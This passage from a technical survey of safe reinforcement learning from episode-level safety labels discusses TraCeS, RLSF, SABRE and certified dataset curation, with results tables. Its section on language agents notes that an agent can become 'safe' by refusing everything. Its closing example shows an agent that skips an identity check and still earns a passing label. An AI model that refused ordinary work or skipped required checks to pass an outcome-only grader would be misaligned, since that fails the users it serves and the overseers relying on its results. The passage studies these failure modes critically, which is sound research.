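Violation credit differs from the hidden cost. Suppose the labeller tolerates 25 unsafe steps and rejects the episode at the 26th. A perfect estimator would give all the credit to the 26th step, although all 26 contributed equally to the total cost. Low and colleagues don't try to recover the true costs. Their policy can still learn to avoid the earlier unsafe steps, because PPO-Lagrangian estimates the future cost that each action leads to, and using up the tolerance early makes a later penalty more likely. TraCeS makes this possible by giving the policy and the cost critic a running summary of the episode so far.

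### Training the estimator

A small recurrent network produces that summary and updates it after each state and action. A second network compares the summaries from before and after a step and outputs the parameters of a log-normal distribution, which produces only positive numbers. TraCeS draws a number from this distribution and uses it as the step's surrogate cost, so the factor always stays between 0 and 1. It also caps each step's cost at 7, which corresponds to a factor of about 0.0009, because extreme values would make training unstable.

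The estimator learns by minimising the *cross-entropy* between its predictions and the labels. The loss is −log q for an accepted episode and −log(1 − q) for a rejected one. In the driving example, where q is 0.24, the loss is 0.27 if the labeller rejects the episode and 1.43 if the labeller accepts it.

Since the loss depends only on the sum of the surrogate costs, a rejection pushes all four costs up equally, and an acceptance pushes all four down. As in return decomposition, the differences between steps come from comparing episodes. Keeping to the lane also occurs in many accepted episodes, which push its cost back towards zero, but swerving at speed rarely occurs in them, so its cost stays high. A harmless habit that occurs mostly in rejected episodes can therefore end up with a high cost too.

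### Where the budget comes from

Low and colleagues don't know the labeller's tolerance, so they constrain something that the labels measure directly. They require the policy to produce acceptable episodes at a rate of at least d, and set d to 0.9 in their experiments. If the estimator is accurate, this means

average of q_H ≥ d.

The constraint is not yet in a form that PPO-Lagrangian can use, because q_H is a product over steps and the algorithm needs a sum. Taking the logarithm of each q_H gives a sum, but the average of the logarithms is not the logarithm of the average. By *Jensen's inequality*, the logarithm of an average is always at least as large as the average of the logarithms:

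log(average of q_H) ≥ average of log q_H.

TraCeS therefore requires the smaller quantity, on the right, to be at least log d. Changing the signs turns this into an ordinary cost constraint:

average total surrogate cost ≤ −log d.

For d = 0.9, the surrogate budget is 0.105. The driving episode above uses more than 13 times that amount, so a policy can stay within the budget only if such episodes are rare.

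A policy that meets the surrogate budget also meets the original requirement, as long as the estimator is accurate for the episodes that policy produces. But a policy can meet the requirement and still exceed the budget. If 95 episodes in 100 have a q of 0.99 and the other five have a q of 0.01, the average q is 0.94, which satisfies the requirement, but the average surrogate cost is 0.24, more than twice the budget. With these two values of q, the budget allows only about 2% of episodes to be bad, rather than 10%. A more confident estimator makes the limit even stricter, so d is a poor guide to the acceptance rate that training will target.

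Low and colleagues prove that the gap in Jensen's inequality is at most the variance of q divided by 2ε², where ε is the smallest q the estimator can output. For long episodes, ε can be so small that the bound has little practical use, and they call it a worst-case diagnostic. A large gap lowers the policy's reward but does not make it less safe.

An estimator that underestimates the cost of unfamiliar behaviour can remove this safety margin, because the policy can then meet the surrogate budget with episodes the labeller would reject. Discounting weakens the guarantee and can also remove the margin. Low and colleagues use a discounted sum for continuing tasks, and with their discount factor of 0.99, a surrogate cost at step 500 counts for less than 1% of its value.

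In tests on four tasks, lowering d from 0.99 to 0.9 made little difference. At 0.8, the average true cost went slightly over the hidden limit on one task, and at 0.5 it was over the limit on all four.

### Choosing which episodes to label

The policy changes throughout training, so TraCeS regularly collects new labels to update the estimator. It ranks recent episodes by the *coefficient of variation* of their total surrogate cost, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. An episode with an estimated cost of 0.1 ± 0.1 scores 1, while one with a cost of 5 ± 1 scores 0.2. The labeller therefore sees the first episode, whose label is uncertain, before the second, which is almost certainly a violation. Once there are at least 20 newly selected episodes, the estimator trains on them together with stored older ones.

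The standard deviation comes from the estimator's own output, so selection by uncertainty can miss episodes where the estimate is wrong but its standard deviation is low. With 1,000 labelled episodes per run, it still did somewhat better than random selection. Policies trained with random selection exceeded the hidden limit on two of twelve tasks, Hopper and BallRun, while those trained with selection by uncertainty stayed within it on all twelve. Differences on the other ten tasks were mostly small.

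### Results on twelve control tasks

The tasks come from three sets of simulated robot problems. In the MuJoCo tasks, a walking or running robot must move forward without going too fast. In the Circle tasks, a simple robot or car must circle an area without crossing its boundaries, and in the Run tasks, a robot must travel between two safety boundaries. An episode is acceptable if it has at most 25 unsafe steps. A program labeled each episode using the true record of unsafe steps, but TraCeS received neither that record nor the limit.

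The main experiments did not use one label per episode. In the MuJoCo and Circle tasks, the labeller gave a checkpoint label every 20 steps, and in the Run tasks every 5 steps. A 1,000-step episode therefore came with 50 labels. Because a violation can't be undone, these 50 labels amount to one answer, which is the first checkpoint by which the episode had become unacceptable, or "none". That answer has 51 possible values and can carry up to 5.7 bits, compared with one bit for a final label. (Low and colleagues also ran a smaller test with only final labels, which generally gave weaker results.)

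Low and colleagues trained the estimator on an existing dataset before the policy began to learn, and at that point it predicted 89% to 97% of held-out labels correctly. The label counts below exclude that dataset. When they skipped this pretraining in four tasks, the policies still stayed within the limit on average but earned 2% to 18% less reward than in the main runs.

The table gives the average reward, with the average true cost in brackets. CPPO-PID, Stooke and colleagues' improved Lagrangian method, receives the true costs and the limit. RLSF, described in the next part of this section, receives the limit but not the costs. The simple baseline receives neither, so it estimates a cost for each step and a limit for the total. Shifting the estimated total and the limit by the same amount doesn't change its predictions.

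| Task | CPPO-PID | RLSF | Simple baseline | TraCeS | Episodes labelled for TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 46.8 (29.4) | 41.9 (1.6) | 40.2 (25.3) | 43.2 (16.2) | 5,830 |
| PointCircle2 | 41.3 (22.8) | 39.9 (2.6) | 40.2 (22.7) | 41.1 (19.8) | 5,465 |
| CarCircle1 | 17.9 (23.7) | 14.3 (33.8) | 18.0 (28.2) | 17.4 (11.3) | 4,005 |
| CarCircle2 | 14.9 (22.6) | 13.7 (20.2) | 15.3 (44.0) | 15.2 (11.9) | 4,341 |
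| Ant | 3,285 (12.8) | 2,221 (5.8) | 3,097 (20.3) | 2,885 (19.5) | 4,657 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 (3.6) | 2,469 (0.5) | 2,624 (99.7) | 2,373 (22.4) | 2,749 |
| Hopper | 1,357 (12.7) | 1,578 (20.4) | 1,620 (284.2) | 1,611 (17.1) | 2,993 |
| Walker2d | 2,563 (14.0) | 2,798 (0.3) | 2,491 (16.7) | 2,211 (24.1) | 5,735 |
| AntRun | 676 (22.6) | not run | 655 (33.3) | 591 (21.4) | 6,521 |
| BallRun | 455 (3.7) | not run | 486 (35.3) | 457 (24.7) | 2,627 |
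| CarRun | 568 (14.8) | not run | 569 (13.3) | 568 (23.3) | 8,832 |
| DroneRun | 450 (10.2) | not run | 446 (18.1) | 440 (13.6) | 3,494 |

TraCeS is the only method in the table whose average cost stayed within 25 on all twelve tasks. The simple baseline did so on five. Even with the true costs, plain PPO-Lagrangian, which isn't in the table, did so on only seven, probably because of the oscillations described above.

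Training without access to the costs reduced TraCeS's reward mainly on Ant, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and AntRun, where its reward was 12% to 21% lower than CPPO-PID's. TraCeS also had higher costs on the first three, so caution doesn't explain most of this loss. On HalfCheetah, its reward was a fifth lower than CPPO-PID's, and its policy was unsafe for six times as many steps. On seven of the other eight tasks, its reward was higher than CPPO-PID's or within 3% of it.

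TraCeS seems more reliable than the simple baseline, but not better at earning reward. The baseline kept within the limit of 25 on five of the twelve tasks, and on four of those it earned more than TraCeS, though sometimes only slightly. The baseline used 12,000 labelled episodes on each Circle task and 6,000 on each of the others. TraCeS needed fewer on ten tasks and more on AntRun and CarRun. When both methods had only 1,000 labelled episodes, the baseline stayed within the limit on two tasks and TraCeS on all twelve, although TraCeS's reward on Walker2d fell by a quarter.

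A policy's average cost can be within the limit even if many of its episodes would be rejected. If the cost is 26 in six episodes out of ten and 20 in the other four, the average is 23.6, but only 40% of the episodes are acceptable. Low and colleagues trained for an acceptance rate of 90% but reported average costs on these tasks, so the table doesn't show how often the labeller would have rejected the final policies. Costs also varied between runs. On PointCircle2 with 1,000 labelled episodes, the average was 22.1 and the standard deviation across runs was 17.7, so some runs probably went well over the limit.

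### Wrong labels and a human labeller

Low and colleagues tested the effect of labelling mistakes by flipping each checkpoint label with a fixed probability, using 1,000 labelled episodes per run. The table shows the average true cost, again with a hidden limit of 25.

| Task | No errors | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
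| AntRun | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |

Low and colleagues conclude that TraCeS is robust to moderate noise, which holds for three of the tasks, but on Hopper the policy exceeded the limit at every error rate. Reward sometimes fell even when the policy stayed within the limit, as on AntRun, where it dropped by 26% with a tenth of the labels wrong. The test is also mild, because random errors in 50 labels for the same episode partly cancel out. A person who consistently overlooks one kind of danger would do more damage.

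In the only test with human labels, one person watched HalfCheetah episodes of 150 steps and rejected those in which the robot fell over. The researchers turned off the reward for running, so the policy learned only from the safety labels. After 100 labelled episodes per run, the robot stayed upright in 20 of 30 evaluation episodes with TraCeS, 15 with RLSF and 10 with the simple baseline. TraCeS's lead over RLSF could easily be chance, and its success rate of about 67% is far below an acceptance rate of 90%.

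### Copying the label to every step

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) introduced Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). The method assumes that every state-action pair is either safe or unsafe, and that the designer knows how many unsafe steps to allow. The evaluator labels a segment, which can be the whole episode, as unsafe if it contains even one unsafe step.

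Under this rule, the chance that a segment is safe is the product of the chances for its steps. Chirra and colleagues found that training on this product directly made the updates vanish or explode. If a classifier considers each of 1,000 steps 99% likely to be safe, the product is only 0.00004. (TraCeS does train on a product, with a cap on each step's cost to keep the updates stable.) RLSF instead copies the segment's label to every step in it and trains an ordinary classifier on single steps. With enough data, the classifier's estimate for a state-action pair approaches

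appearances in safe segments / appearances in all segments,

and RLSF treats the pair as unsafe if this is below one half.

If the evaluator makes no mistakes, a truly unsafe pair never appears in a safe segment, so RLSF always classifies it as unsafe. But RLSF can also classify a harmless pair as unsafe. For example, if a gentle turn occurs 40 times in safe segments and 60 times in unsafe ones, its estimate is 0.4 and it gets a cost of 1. Given enough data on every pair, RLSF can therefore overestimate costs but not underestimate them, so a policy that stays within the limit on the learned costs also stays within it on the true costs.

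Overestimates of danger are hard to correct, because a policy that avoids gentle turns never produces the episodes that would show they are harmless. When Chirra and colleagues kept only the most recent feedback, their policies became overly conservative. To save labels, RLSF requests them only for episodes that contain enough states unlike any the evaluator has already seen, so it requests fewer as training goes on.

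Chirra and colleagues used whole-episode labels in seven tasks that allowed no unsafe steps. On Walker2d, RLSF's average return was 94% of the return from the best PPO-Lagrangian run that used true costs, and 0.05% of RLSF's steps were unsafe. On Car Circle, its return was 65% of the best run's, and 0.54% of its steps were unsafe, or nearly three steps in a 500-step episode.

The harder tasks used a separate label for every step. In the Goal and Push tasks, the robots touch small obstacles only briefly, and these contacts are hard to detect from one label on a long episode. In the driving tasks, an untrained policy was so unsafe that the evaluator would have had to label every long segment unsafe. This is the safety version of the all-success problem from an earlier section.

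In the TraCeS experiments, Low and colleagues gave RLSF the same labels as TraCeS, which record whether the total cost so far has passed 25. Chirra and colleagues designed RLSF for labels that record whether a segment contains any unsafe step, so the comparison did not test it under its intended conditions. An episode with 20 unsafe steps would count as safe under Low and colleagues' rule and unsafe under Chirra and colleagues'.

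### How far over the limit?

A safe-or-unsafe label doesn't distinguish an episode that barely exceeded the limit from one that exceeded it tenfold. A conventional budget limits the average cost, so a learner that uses one has to estimate how far unsafe episodes exceeded the limit. TraCeS avoids this by limiting how often violations occur.

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, try to train a constrained policy without knowing the costs or the limit. Their labeller marks each episode as safe or unsafe and also says which of two episodes was safer. They found that a standard Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons underestimates the average cost. One serious violation often leads to others, as when a robot hits one obstacle and then hits more, so a few episodes have very high costs. The model can rank these episodes correctly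 but still estimate costs for them that are too close to those of other episodes. To correct this, they add a margin called a *dead zone*, which pushes the estimated cost of unsafe episodes further above the limit. During training, the method adjusts the margin until the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the share in the labels.

On a navigation task with a cost limit of 20, the method achieved a return of 23.4 at a true cost of 18.5, almost the same return as PPO-Lagrangian with true costs. The standard model exceeded the limit with a cost of 27.0. RLSF had a cost of only 8.2 but a return of only 5.8, which supports Chirra and colleagues' own warning about overestimated costs. The labels in these experiments came from the simulator and contained no errors.

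### Labels on single actions, and violations during training

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) also uses safe-or-unsafe labels, but each label applies to one action in one state. Its algorithm, SABRE, keeps all the safety rules that fit the labels so far and follows only policies that are safe under all of them. Among these, it looks for policies that lead to states where the rules classify some action differently, and requests labels for those actions after the episode ends. Each label eliminates some rules, which makes more policies available.

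The labeller can judge an action that nobody has taken, so SABRE can learn that driving off a staircase is unsafe without trying it. Under its assumptions, it never takes an unsafe action during training, but those assumptions are demanding. The list of rules must include the true one, and the designer must supply a policy already known to be safe, such as standing still.

SABRE needs relatively few labels. Reducing the allowed shortfall in return from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the proven bound on episodes by at least ten, but only about doubles the bound on labels. In a small test with five-step episodes, SABRE reached a nearly optimal return without taking any unsafe actions, and it queried roughly 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. Bennett and colleagues present this test as a proof of concept, and it does not show how well the method would work on a robot with hundreds of steps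 per episode.

A label on a whole episode can't offer the same protection, because it comes only after the episode has run. TraCeS and RLSF also need episodes labeled unsafe to learn where the limit lies, and both rely on PPO-Lagrangian, which lets the policy exceed its budget while λ adjusts. Low and colleagues say that TraCeS is designed for eventual compliance and can produce unsafe episodes early in training. To reduce physical risk, they suggest collecting labels in simulation before deployment or adding a separate safety filter that blocks dangerous actions during training.

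## When is a coarse safety label enough?

Most of the TraCeS policies in the previous section learned from checkpoint labels, as many as 50 per episode. In a harder test, Low and colleagues provided only one label, at the end of each episode. They used 5,000 labelled episodes per run on four tasks and kept the hidden limit of 25 unsafe steps. The table compares the results with runs that had a fifth as many labelled episodes but also had checkpoint labels. These came every 20 steps on Ant and HalfCheetah and every 5 steps on the shorter AntRun and CarRun. Each cell gives the average cost, with the reward in brackets.

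| Task | 5,000 episodes, final label only | 1,000 episodes, with checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.6 (2,519) | 16.3 (2,522) |
| CarRun | 6.2 (511) | 21.4 (566) |
| AntRun | 26.6 (518) | 23.0 (494) |
| HalfCheetah | 50.8 (1,530) | 21.3 (2,086) |

Final labels alone were enough on Ant and CarRun. On AntRun the policy went slightly over the limit, and on HalfCheetah it averaged twice the limit. The standard deviation across HalfCheetah runs was 51.6, about as large as the average, so some runs probably stayed within the limit while others reached several times the limit.

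The label budgets differ, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of checkpoints. 1,000 episodes with 50 checkpoints each provide at most 5,700 bits (5.7 per episode), while 5,000 final labels provide at most 5,000 bits, so the two columns are fairly close by this measure. The results are almost identical on Ant, but the checkpoints did much better on HalfCheetah. Checkpoints also located each violation within a 20-step interval, which a final label cannot do.

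Low and colleagues also varied the spacing of checkpoints, with 1,000 labelled episodes in every run. Again, the reward is in brackets.

| Task | Every 20 steps | Every 40 steps | Every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 (2,522) | 14.3 (2,767) | 14.0 (2,803) |
| HalfCheetah | 21.3 (2,086) | 28.3 (2,131) | 22.6 (1,991) |
| Hopper | 18.0 (1,426) | 24.5 (1,505) | 26.3 (1,502) |
| Walker2d | 22.6 (1,657) | 29.6 (1,398) | 28.0 (1,380) |

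With fewer checkpoints, the estimator has fewer before-and-after comparisons within an episode, so it is less able to separate behaviour that causes violations from behaviour that accompanies them. Results worsened most on Walker2d. Low and colleagues suggest that good Walker2d policies operate close to the limit, so small errors in assigning credit change the policy noticeably. They think Ant and HalfCheetah may have more room below the limit, or violations that are easier to recognise.

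This explanation is plausible for Walker2d but doesn't fit HalfCheetah well. In all four tasks, the robot earns reward by running fast and incurs costs by exceeding a speed limit, so the best policy should run close to that limit. The HalfCheetah policy also exceeded the cost limit with checkpoints every 40 steps, and it had by far the worst result with final labels alone.

### How much a safety label can teach

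If one violation makes an episode unsafe, a "safe" label means every step was safe. Suppose a policy has the same small, independent chance of a violation at each of 1,000 steps. The table shows how often its episodes are safe and how much information each label carries, using the earlier formula for binary labels.

| Chance of a violation per step | Safe episodes | Information per label |
|---|---|---|
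| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 0.0007 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.95 bits |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.45 bits |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 0.01 bits |

Labels are most informative when safe and unsafe episodes are both common. If each step of a 1,000-step episode has an independent 1% chance of a violation, only about one episode in 23,000 is safe. If the chance is one in a million, only about one episode in 1,000 is unsafe. As a policy becomes safer during training and unsafe episodes become rare, its labels therefore become less informative, though labelling each episode takes just as much work.

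The same shortage of unsafe episodes makes a safe policy hard to verify. To be 95% confident that fewer than one episode in 1,000 is unsafe, an evaluator needs about 3,000 labelled episodes in a row without a violation. Choosing which episodes to label, as TraCeS does, can reduce wasted labels, but it can't find violations that the policy never commits.

A tolerance changes which policies produce informative labels. Suppose an episode passes if it has at most 25 unsafe steps, and unsafe steps occur independently. A policy that averages 25 unsafe steps then passes in about 55% of episodes. A policy that averages 10 almost always passes, and one that averages 50 passes less than once in 10,000 episodes. In practice, unsafe steps tend to come in bursts, so the pass rate falls less abruptly as the average rises.

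### Where the exponential lower bound applies

Ren and Xie's lower bound for the all-success rule concerns a learner that sees almost no successful episodes. A safety task is similar when an untrained policy violates the constraint in nearly every episode, as in the driving tasks where Chirra and colleagues had to label individual steps.

Many safety tasks are easier. If only three of 1,000 steps involve a choice between a safe and a dangerous action, choosing at random produces a safe episode one time in eight. If danger depends on something the robot can measure, such as its speed, what it learns at one step applies to all the others, so the amount to learn doesn't grow with episode length. Often there is also an obviously safe policy, such as standing still, and the remaining difficulty is to earn reward while staying safe.

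The bound also does not describe a policy that is already safe in 99.9% of episodes. Such a policy's labels carry little information because failures are rare, but the wait for a failure is inversely proportional to the failure rate and does not double with every extra step.

### Selecting whole episodes

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, use final safety labels to check a training set before any policy learns from it. Their learner works offline and never sees a cost. An episode counts as unsafe if its total cost exceeds a budget of 20 in the five running tasks or 25 in the ten navigation tasks. The method has four stages:

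1. **Learn what danger looks like.** A labeller compares 1,000 pairs of 30-step clips and says which clip in each pair is safer. A small group of neural networks learns a safety value for each state from these comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model on the sum of the values in each clip.
2. **Score every episode.** The score is the average safety value of the states in the episode. Averaging over hundreds of states cancels much of the error in the individual values.
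3. **Choose a cut-off.** The labeller marks 200 randomly drawn episodes as within or over budget. A statistical test uses these labels to decide how many of the highest-scoring episodes to keep.
4. **Copy the selection.** A policy learns to reproduce the actions in the selected episodes, a method called *behaviour cloning*.

The test in the third stage starts with the top 15% of episodes, which contain about 30 of the 200 labelled ones. A selection passes when its labels would be surprising if more than a quarter of its episodes were unsafe. With 30 labelled episodes, at most four can be unsafe. If the first selection passes, the procedure tests the top 20%, then the top 25%, and so on up to 70%, stopping at the first failure. It certifies the last selection that passed.

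The procedure has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than a quarter of the episodes are unsafe. This guarantee requires no assumption about the accuracy of the safety values, because the 200 episodes are a random sample and the scores are fixed before the draw. Poor scores only make it harder to find a selection that passes.

If even the top 15% fails, the procedure returns a selection that it reports as uncertified. The size of that selection comes from a cautious estimate of the share of safe episodes in the data.

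### What a refusal means

With 200 labels, the procedure certified a selection on only four of the 15 tasks and refused on the other 11. Haroon and Fleming show that the chance of a certificate depends on the *purity margin*, which is the permitted unsafe share minus the lowest unsafe share that any cut-off can achieve. The procedure may need thousands of labels if the margin is positive but small, and no number of labels makes a certificate likely if it is negative.

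| Task | Purity margin | Labels needed for an even chance of a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 12.7 points | 140 |
| HalfCheetah | 6.1 points | 501 |
| CarGoal2 | 3.7 points | 1,064 |
| Swimmer | 1.4 points | more than 3,200 |

Haroon and Fleming checked the guarantee by redrawing the labelled sample 2,000 times for each setting. At most 7.8% of the draws in any setting produced a false certificate. But the 10% limit applies to all draws, including those that end in a refusal, so it doesn't mean that 90% of certificates are correct. A certificate deserves much less trust on a task where the procedure usually refuses. On PointGoal1, the procedure certified a selection in 65% of draws with 200 labels, and 7% of those certificates were false. On Ant, it certified a selection in fewer than 1% of draws, and all of those certificates were false.

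### Results on 15 tasks

The table counts the tasks on which each method's average cost stayed within budget.

| Training method | Safety information used | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|
| Copy every episode | None | 2 of 15 |
| Copy a random selection | None | 1 of 15 |
| Calibrated selection | 1,000 clip comparisons and 200 episode labels | 12 of 15 |
| Copy all the safe episodes | A label on every episode | 12 of 15 |
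| Copy all the safe segments | Full cost labels | 2 of 15 |
| CDT, best setting for each task | A cost for every step | 7 of 15 |

The 12 tasks for the calibrated selection include eight on which the procedure had certified nothing. The constrained decision transformer (CDT) is a sequence model that lets a user specify a target total cost. On eight navigation tasks it exceeded the budget at every cost the user requested, but where it was safe, it often earned more reward than the calibrated selection.

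Safer policies usually earned less reward. On PointGoal1, the calibrated policy earned a reward of 7.2 with a safety cost of 8.7, while copying every episode earned 17.5 with a cost of 36.9. In a further test, the method stayed within the cost budget on all five new tasks, but its reward on DroneRun fell from 383 to 42. The drone was safe mainly because it had stopped doing the task well, and the procedure does not detect this kind of failure.

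### A clean training set does not guarantee a safe policy

The certificate covers the episodes in the training set but does not limit the cost of the policy that learns from them. The gap is clearest in Swimmer, where only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, well below the permitted 25%, yet the policy's average cost was 58.9 against a budget of 20. Even a policy that copied only safe episodes had a cost of 36.8. Small copying errors can take a policy into states that the episodes don't cover, where it has no safe behaviour to copy.

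Whether a policy stays within budget also depends on the learning algorithm. When Haroon and Fleming retrained CDT on certified selections from the four certified tasks, all 36 runs stayed within budget, including those on two navigation tasks where CDT had failed with the full data. CPL, which learns a policy directly from comparisons, stayed within budget in 28 of 36 runs. All eight failures were on Walker2d, where the selection kept about a fifth of the original data.

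To assess the policies themselves, Haroon and Fleming had to run them. Pooled over all tasks, at most about 22% of episodes from the calibrated policies exceeded the budget, compared with 63% for policies that copied everything. With 2,000 more episodes per policy and numeric costs, they could certify that the average cost was within budget in every training run on ten of the 15 tasks. These are stronger statements about a particular policy, but an evaluator can make them only after running the policy in the dangerous setting or a simulation of it.

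### Why 200 labels were nearly enough

The clip comparisons contributed little to safety. Haroon and Fleming trained a classifier on the 200 episode labels alone, used it to score episodes in the same way, and kept the same share of them. The resulting policies stayed within budget on 11 of 15 tasks, one fewer than with the comparisons. They also stayed within budget on 11 tasks with 50 labels, and on 13 with 400.

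Haroon and Fleming conclude that coarse labels are enough in these tasks because a few easily measured features of the state separate safe from unsafe episodes. In four of the five running tasks, the safety value learned from comparisons was most sensitive to the input that determines the cost. The number of labelled states doesn't explain the result. An episode label applies loosely to every state in the episode, so 200 labels give the classifier roughly 200,000 labelled states. When Haroon and Fleming used only a hundredth of those states, the unsafe share of the selection rose only from 29% to 35%, and ten tasks stayed within budget.

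The classifier's results depended on which episodes were labelled, and on Swimmer the cost ranged from 21 to 174 across label budgets without falling steadily as labels increased. Someone with a single sample can't tell which tasks have failed. The labels used for training also can't serve as an independent check, so a certificate requires a second sample. When Haroon and Fleming used 100 labels for training and 100 for checking, they obtained certificates in 9% of runs, about as often as with the full method (11%). The comparisons are useful mainly because they leave all 200 labels free for the check.

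Replacing the 200 binary labels with the episodes' numeric costs didn't help either. The policies stayed within budget on 12 tasks instead of 11, a difference well within the variation between samples, and the selections were slightly less pure on 11 tasks. A likely reason is that a model fitted to numeric costs must also learn to distinguish very unsafe episodes from one another. This doesn't affect the selection, because the filter only has to rank episodes and keep the best ones.

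### Why reweighting single steps failed

A more common way to use a safety value is to copy every episode but give more weight to the actions that look safe. Haroon and Fleming tested this on nine tasks, replacing the learned value with either the true cost of each step or the true discounted future cost. With the true step costs, the average cost was 235 on HalfCheetah, against a budget of 20, and 169 on Ant. The learned value gave a lower cost than either exact signal on all nine tasks, because it also marked the states leading up to a violation as dangerous.

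Their proof that this can fail uses a chain like the running example, with one state per step and a safe and a risky choice in each. A single risky choice puts the episode over budget. Suppose a fifth of the recordings come from an expert who always chooses safely, and the rest from a novice who does so 70% of the time. The state doesn't show who is acting, so a policy that copies single steps learns the average of the two, choosing safely 76% of the time at each step, and never learns to behave like the expert for a whole episode.

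Giving safe choices 20 times as much weight raises the figure to 98.4% per step, which is still too low for a long episode. The table shows the chance that the copied policy completes an episode safely.

| Copying method | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step equally | 0.4% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Safe choices weighted 20 times | 73% | 21% | 0.00002% |
| Safe choices weighted 400 times | 98% | 92% | 45% |
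| Only episodes with no risky choice | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The weight has to grow in proportion to the horizon to keep the same chance of a safe episode. Selecting whole episodes works at any horizon, as long as the data include at least one safe episode. Ren and Xie's exponential bound doesn't apply here because every step in their recordings is a separate coin toss, while the expert's safe choices all occur together in the same episodes.

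Real tasks are less extreme, because a robot's state partly reflects its earlier behaviour. On PointGoal1, five of 11 ways of reweighting steps kept the cost within budget. The safest of these had a cost of 16.4, compared with 8.8 for selection, but earned more reward. On two other navigation tasks, none of nine versions stayed within budget.

Step-level credit may still be useful for safety. Haroon and Fleming's finding concerns methods that only change how closely a policy copies each recorded action, whereas TraCeS trains on new episodes and accounts for later costs.

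### Conditions for a usable label

These experiments suggest five conditions under which a safe-or-unsafe label on a whole episode can be enough. The evidence for them varies.

| Condition | Status |
|---|---|
| Violations can't be undone | Assumed by TraCeS, never varied |
| The state reveals the danger | Tested where it holds; failure where it doesn't is inferred |
| The data include safe and unsafe episodes | Tested |
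| There is room between high reward and the limit | Inferred, with mixed evidence |
| Labels follow a consistent rule | Tested for random errors only |

**Irreversible violations.** All the tests used costs that only accumulate, so none shows what happens when later steps can repair a problem. If a cleaning robot made a mess and then tidied it up, the labeller would accept the episode, and TraCeS's estimator would have to treat making the mess as nearly harmless. Haroon and Fleming's statistical guarantee doesn't require violations to be irreversible, because it uses labels on finished episodes.

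The success of the 200-label classifier is good evidence that a small number of labels can be enough when the state reveals the danger. Neither set of experiments hid the danger from the learner, but Haroon and Fleming ran a related test on a PointGoal1 layout. When they set the robot's recorded speed to zero, the correlation between the safety value and the distance to the nearest hazard fell from 0.43 to 0.09. Their scores would probably have been much less useful on this task if the state had left out speed.

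Haroon and Fleming varied the data by removing safe or unsafe episodes to create 198 artificial datasets. When no cut-off could bring the unsafe share below a quarter, the procedure certified a selection in at most 8% of draws. Once the purity margin reached about 20 points, it almost always certified one. On PointButton2 and PointCircle2, even copying all the safe episodes produced an unsafe policy, so better labels on the same data wouldn't have solved the task for a method that copies episodes.

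Low and colleagues' explanation for Walker2d implies that labels work better when a policy can earn a high reward while staying well below the cost limit. They didn't vary this gap on its own, but they repeated four tasks with the limit raised from 25 to 50. The average cost stayed within the new limit on all four, yet the reward was lower than in the main experiments on three of them. The numbers of labelled episodes differed, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that a looser limit alone makes coarse labels more effective.

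**Consistent labels.** Random errors did limited damage in most of the tests. Haroon and Fleming flipped up to 30% of the clip comparisons, which made the selections less pure but didn't push false certificates above the permitted 10%. However, the guarantee relies on the 200 episode labels, which had no errors. All their labels came from the simulator's true costs. Low and colleagues list drifting standards as a limitation of TraCeS, for example when an operator becomes stricter over time.

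### Language agents

Several projects train language agents from a single safety judgement on each episode. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the all-steps rule for agents that operate a computer. A detector checks for forbidden events after every action, and one such event reduces the safety reward for the whole episode from 1 to 0. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a language model scores complete episodes of tool use, and the agent learns from the scores through GRPO. The paper explains that it uses episode-level scores because the correct action at each step is usually unknown. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) ranks pairs of complete episodes by safety or helpfulness and trains the agent to prefer the better one.

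These projects show that episode-level safety labels are practical for language agents, but not that they are enough. The rarity of violations is likely to matter here too. If an agent commits a violation in one episode out of 1,000, a group of eight episodes has less than a 1% chance of containing one, and the safety reward gives GRPO no training signal in groups without one. *StepSafe* (2026), which trains monitors to step in before an agent causes harm, cites GRPO's limited ability to assign credit to individual decisions as a reason to go beyond outcome rewards.

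An agent can also become safe by ceasing to be useful, as the drone did. *RUBAS* (2026) scores each episode against a rubric written for that case. Its training set has 2,000 harmful cases, 235 sensitive ones and only 118 benign ones. If refusal is the right response to a harmful request, an agent that refused everything would respond appropriately to at least 85% of them. The researchers check for collapse with BFCL, a function-calling benchmark. They treat a training run as degenerate if its score falls below 0.5% and most of its answers are repetitive or contain no function call. They then try two more random seeds and report the collapse only if all three runs fail, so a method that collapsed in two of the three could still appear to work.

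For some agents, the single label is coarser than it needs to be. The detector in *Beyond Task Completion* runs after every action, so the position of the first forbidden event is available without extra labelling. Training on that position would be equivalent to having a checkpoint label after every action.

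## What does a final label miss about how the outcome was reached?

The safety labels in the previous section came from a program that could check every step, so an unsafe step anywhere in the episode could change the label. Many final labels depend only on the state in which an episode ends. Suppose a customer-service agent must confirm a caller's identity before refunding an order, and a program labels each episode by checking the order database afterwards.

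| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Database at the end | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode 1 | Finds the order | Confirms the caller's identity | Issues the refund | Refund recorded | 1 |
| Episode 2 | Finds the order | Skips the identity check | Issues the refund | Refund recorded | 1 |

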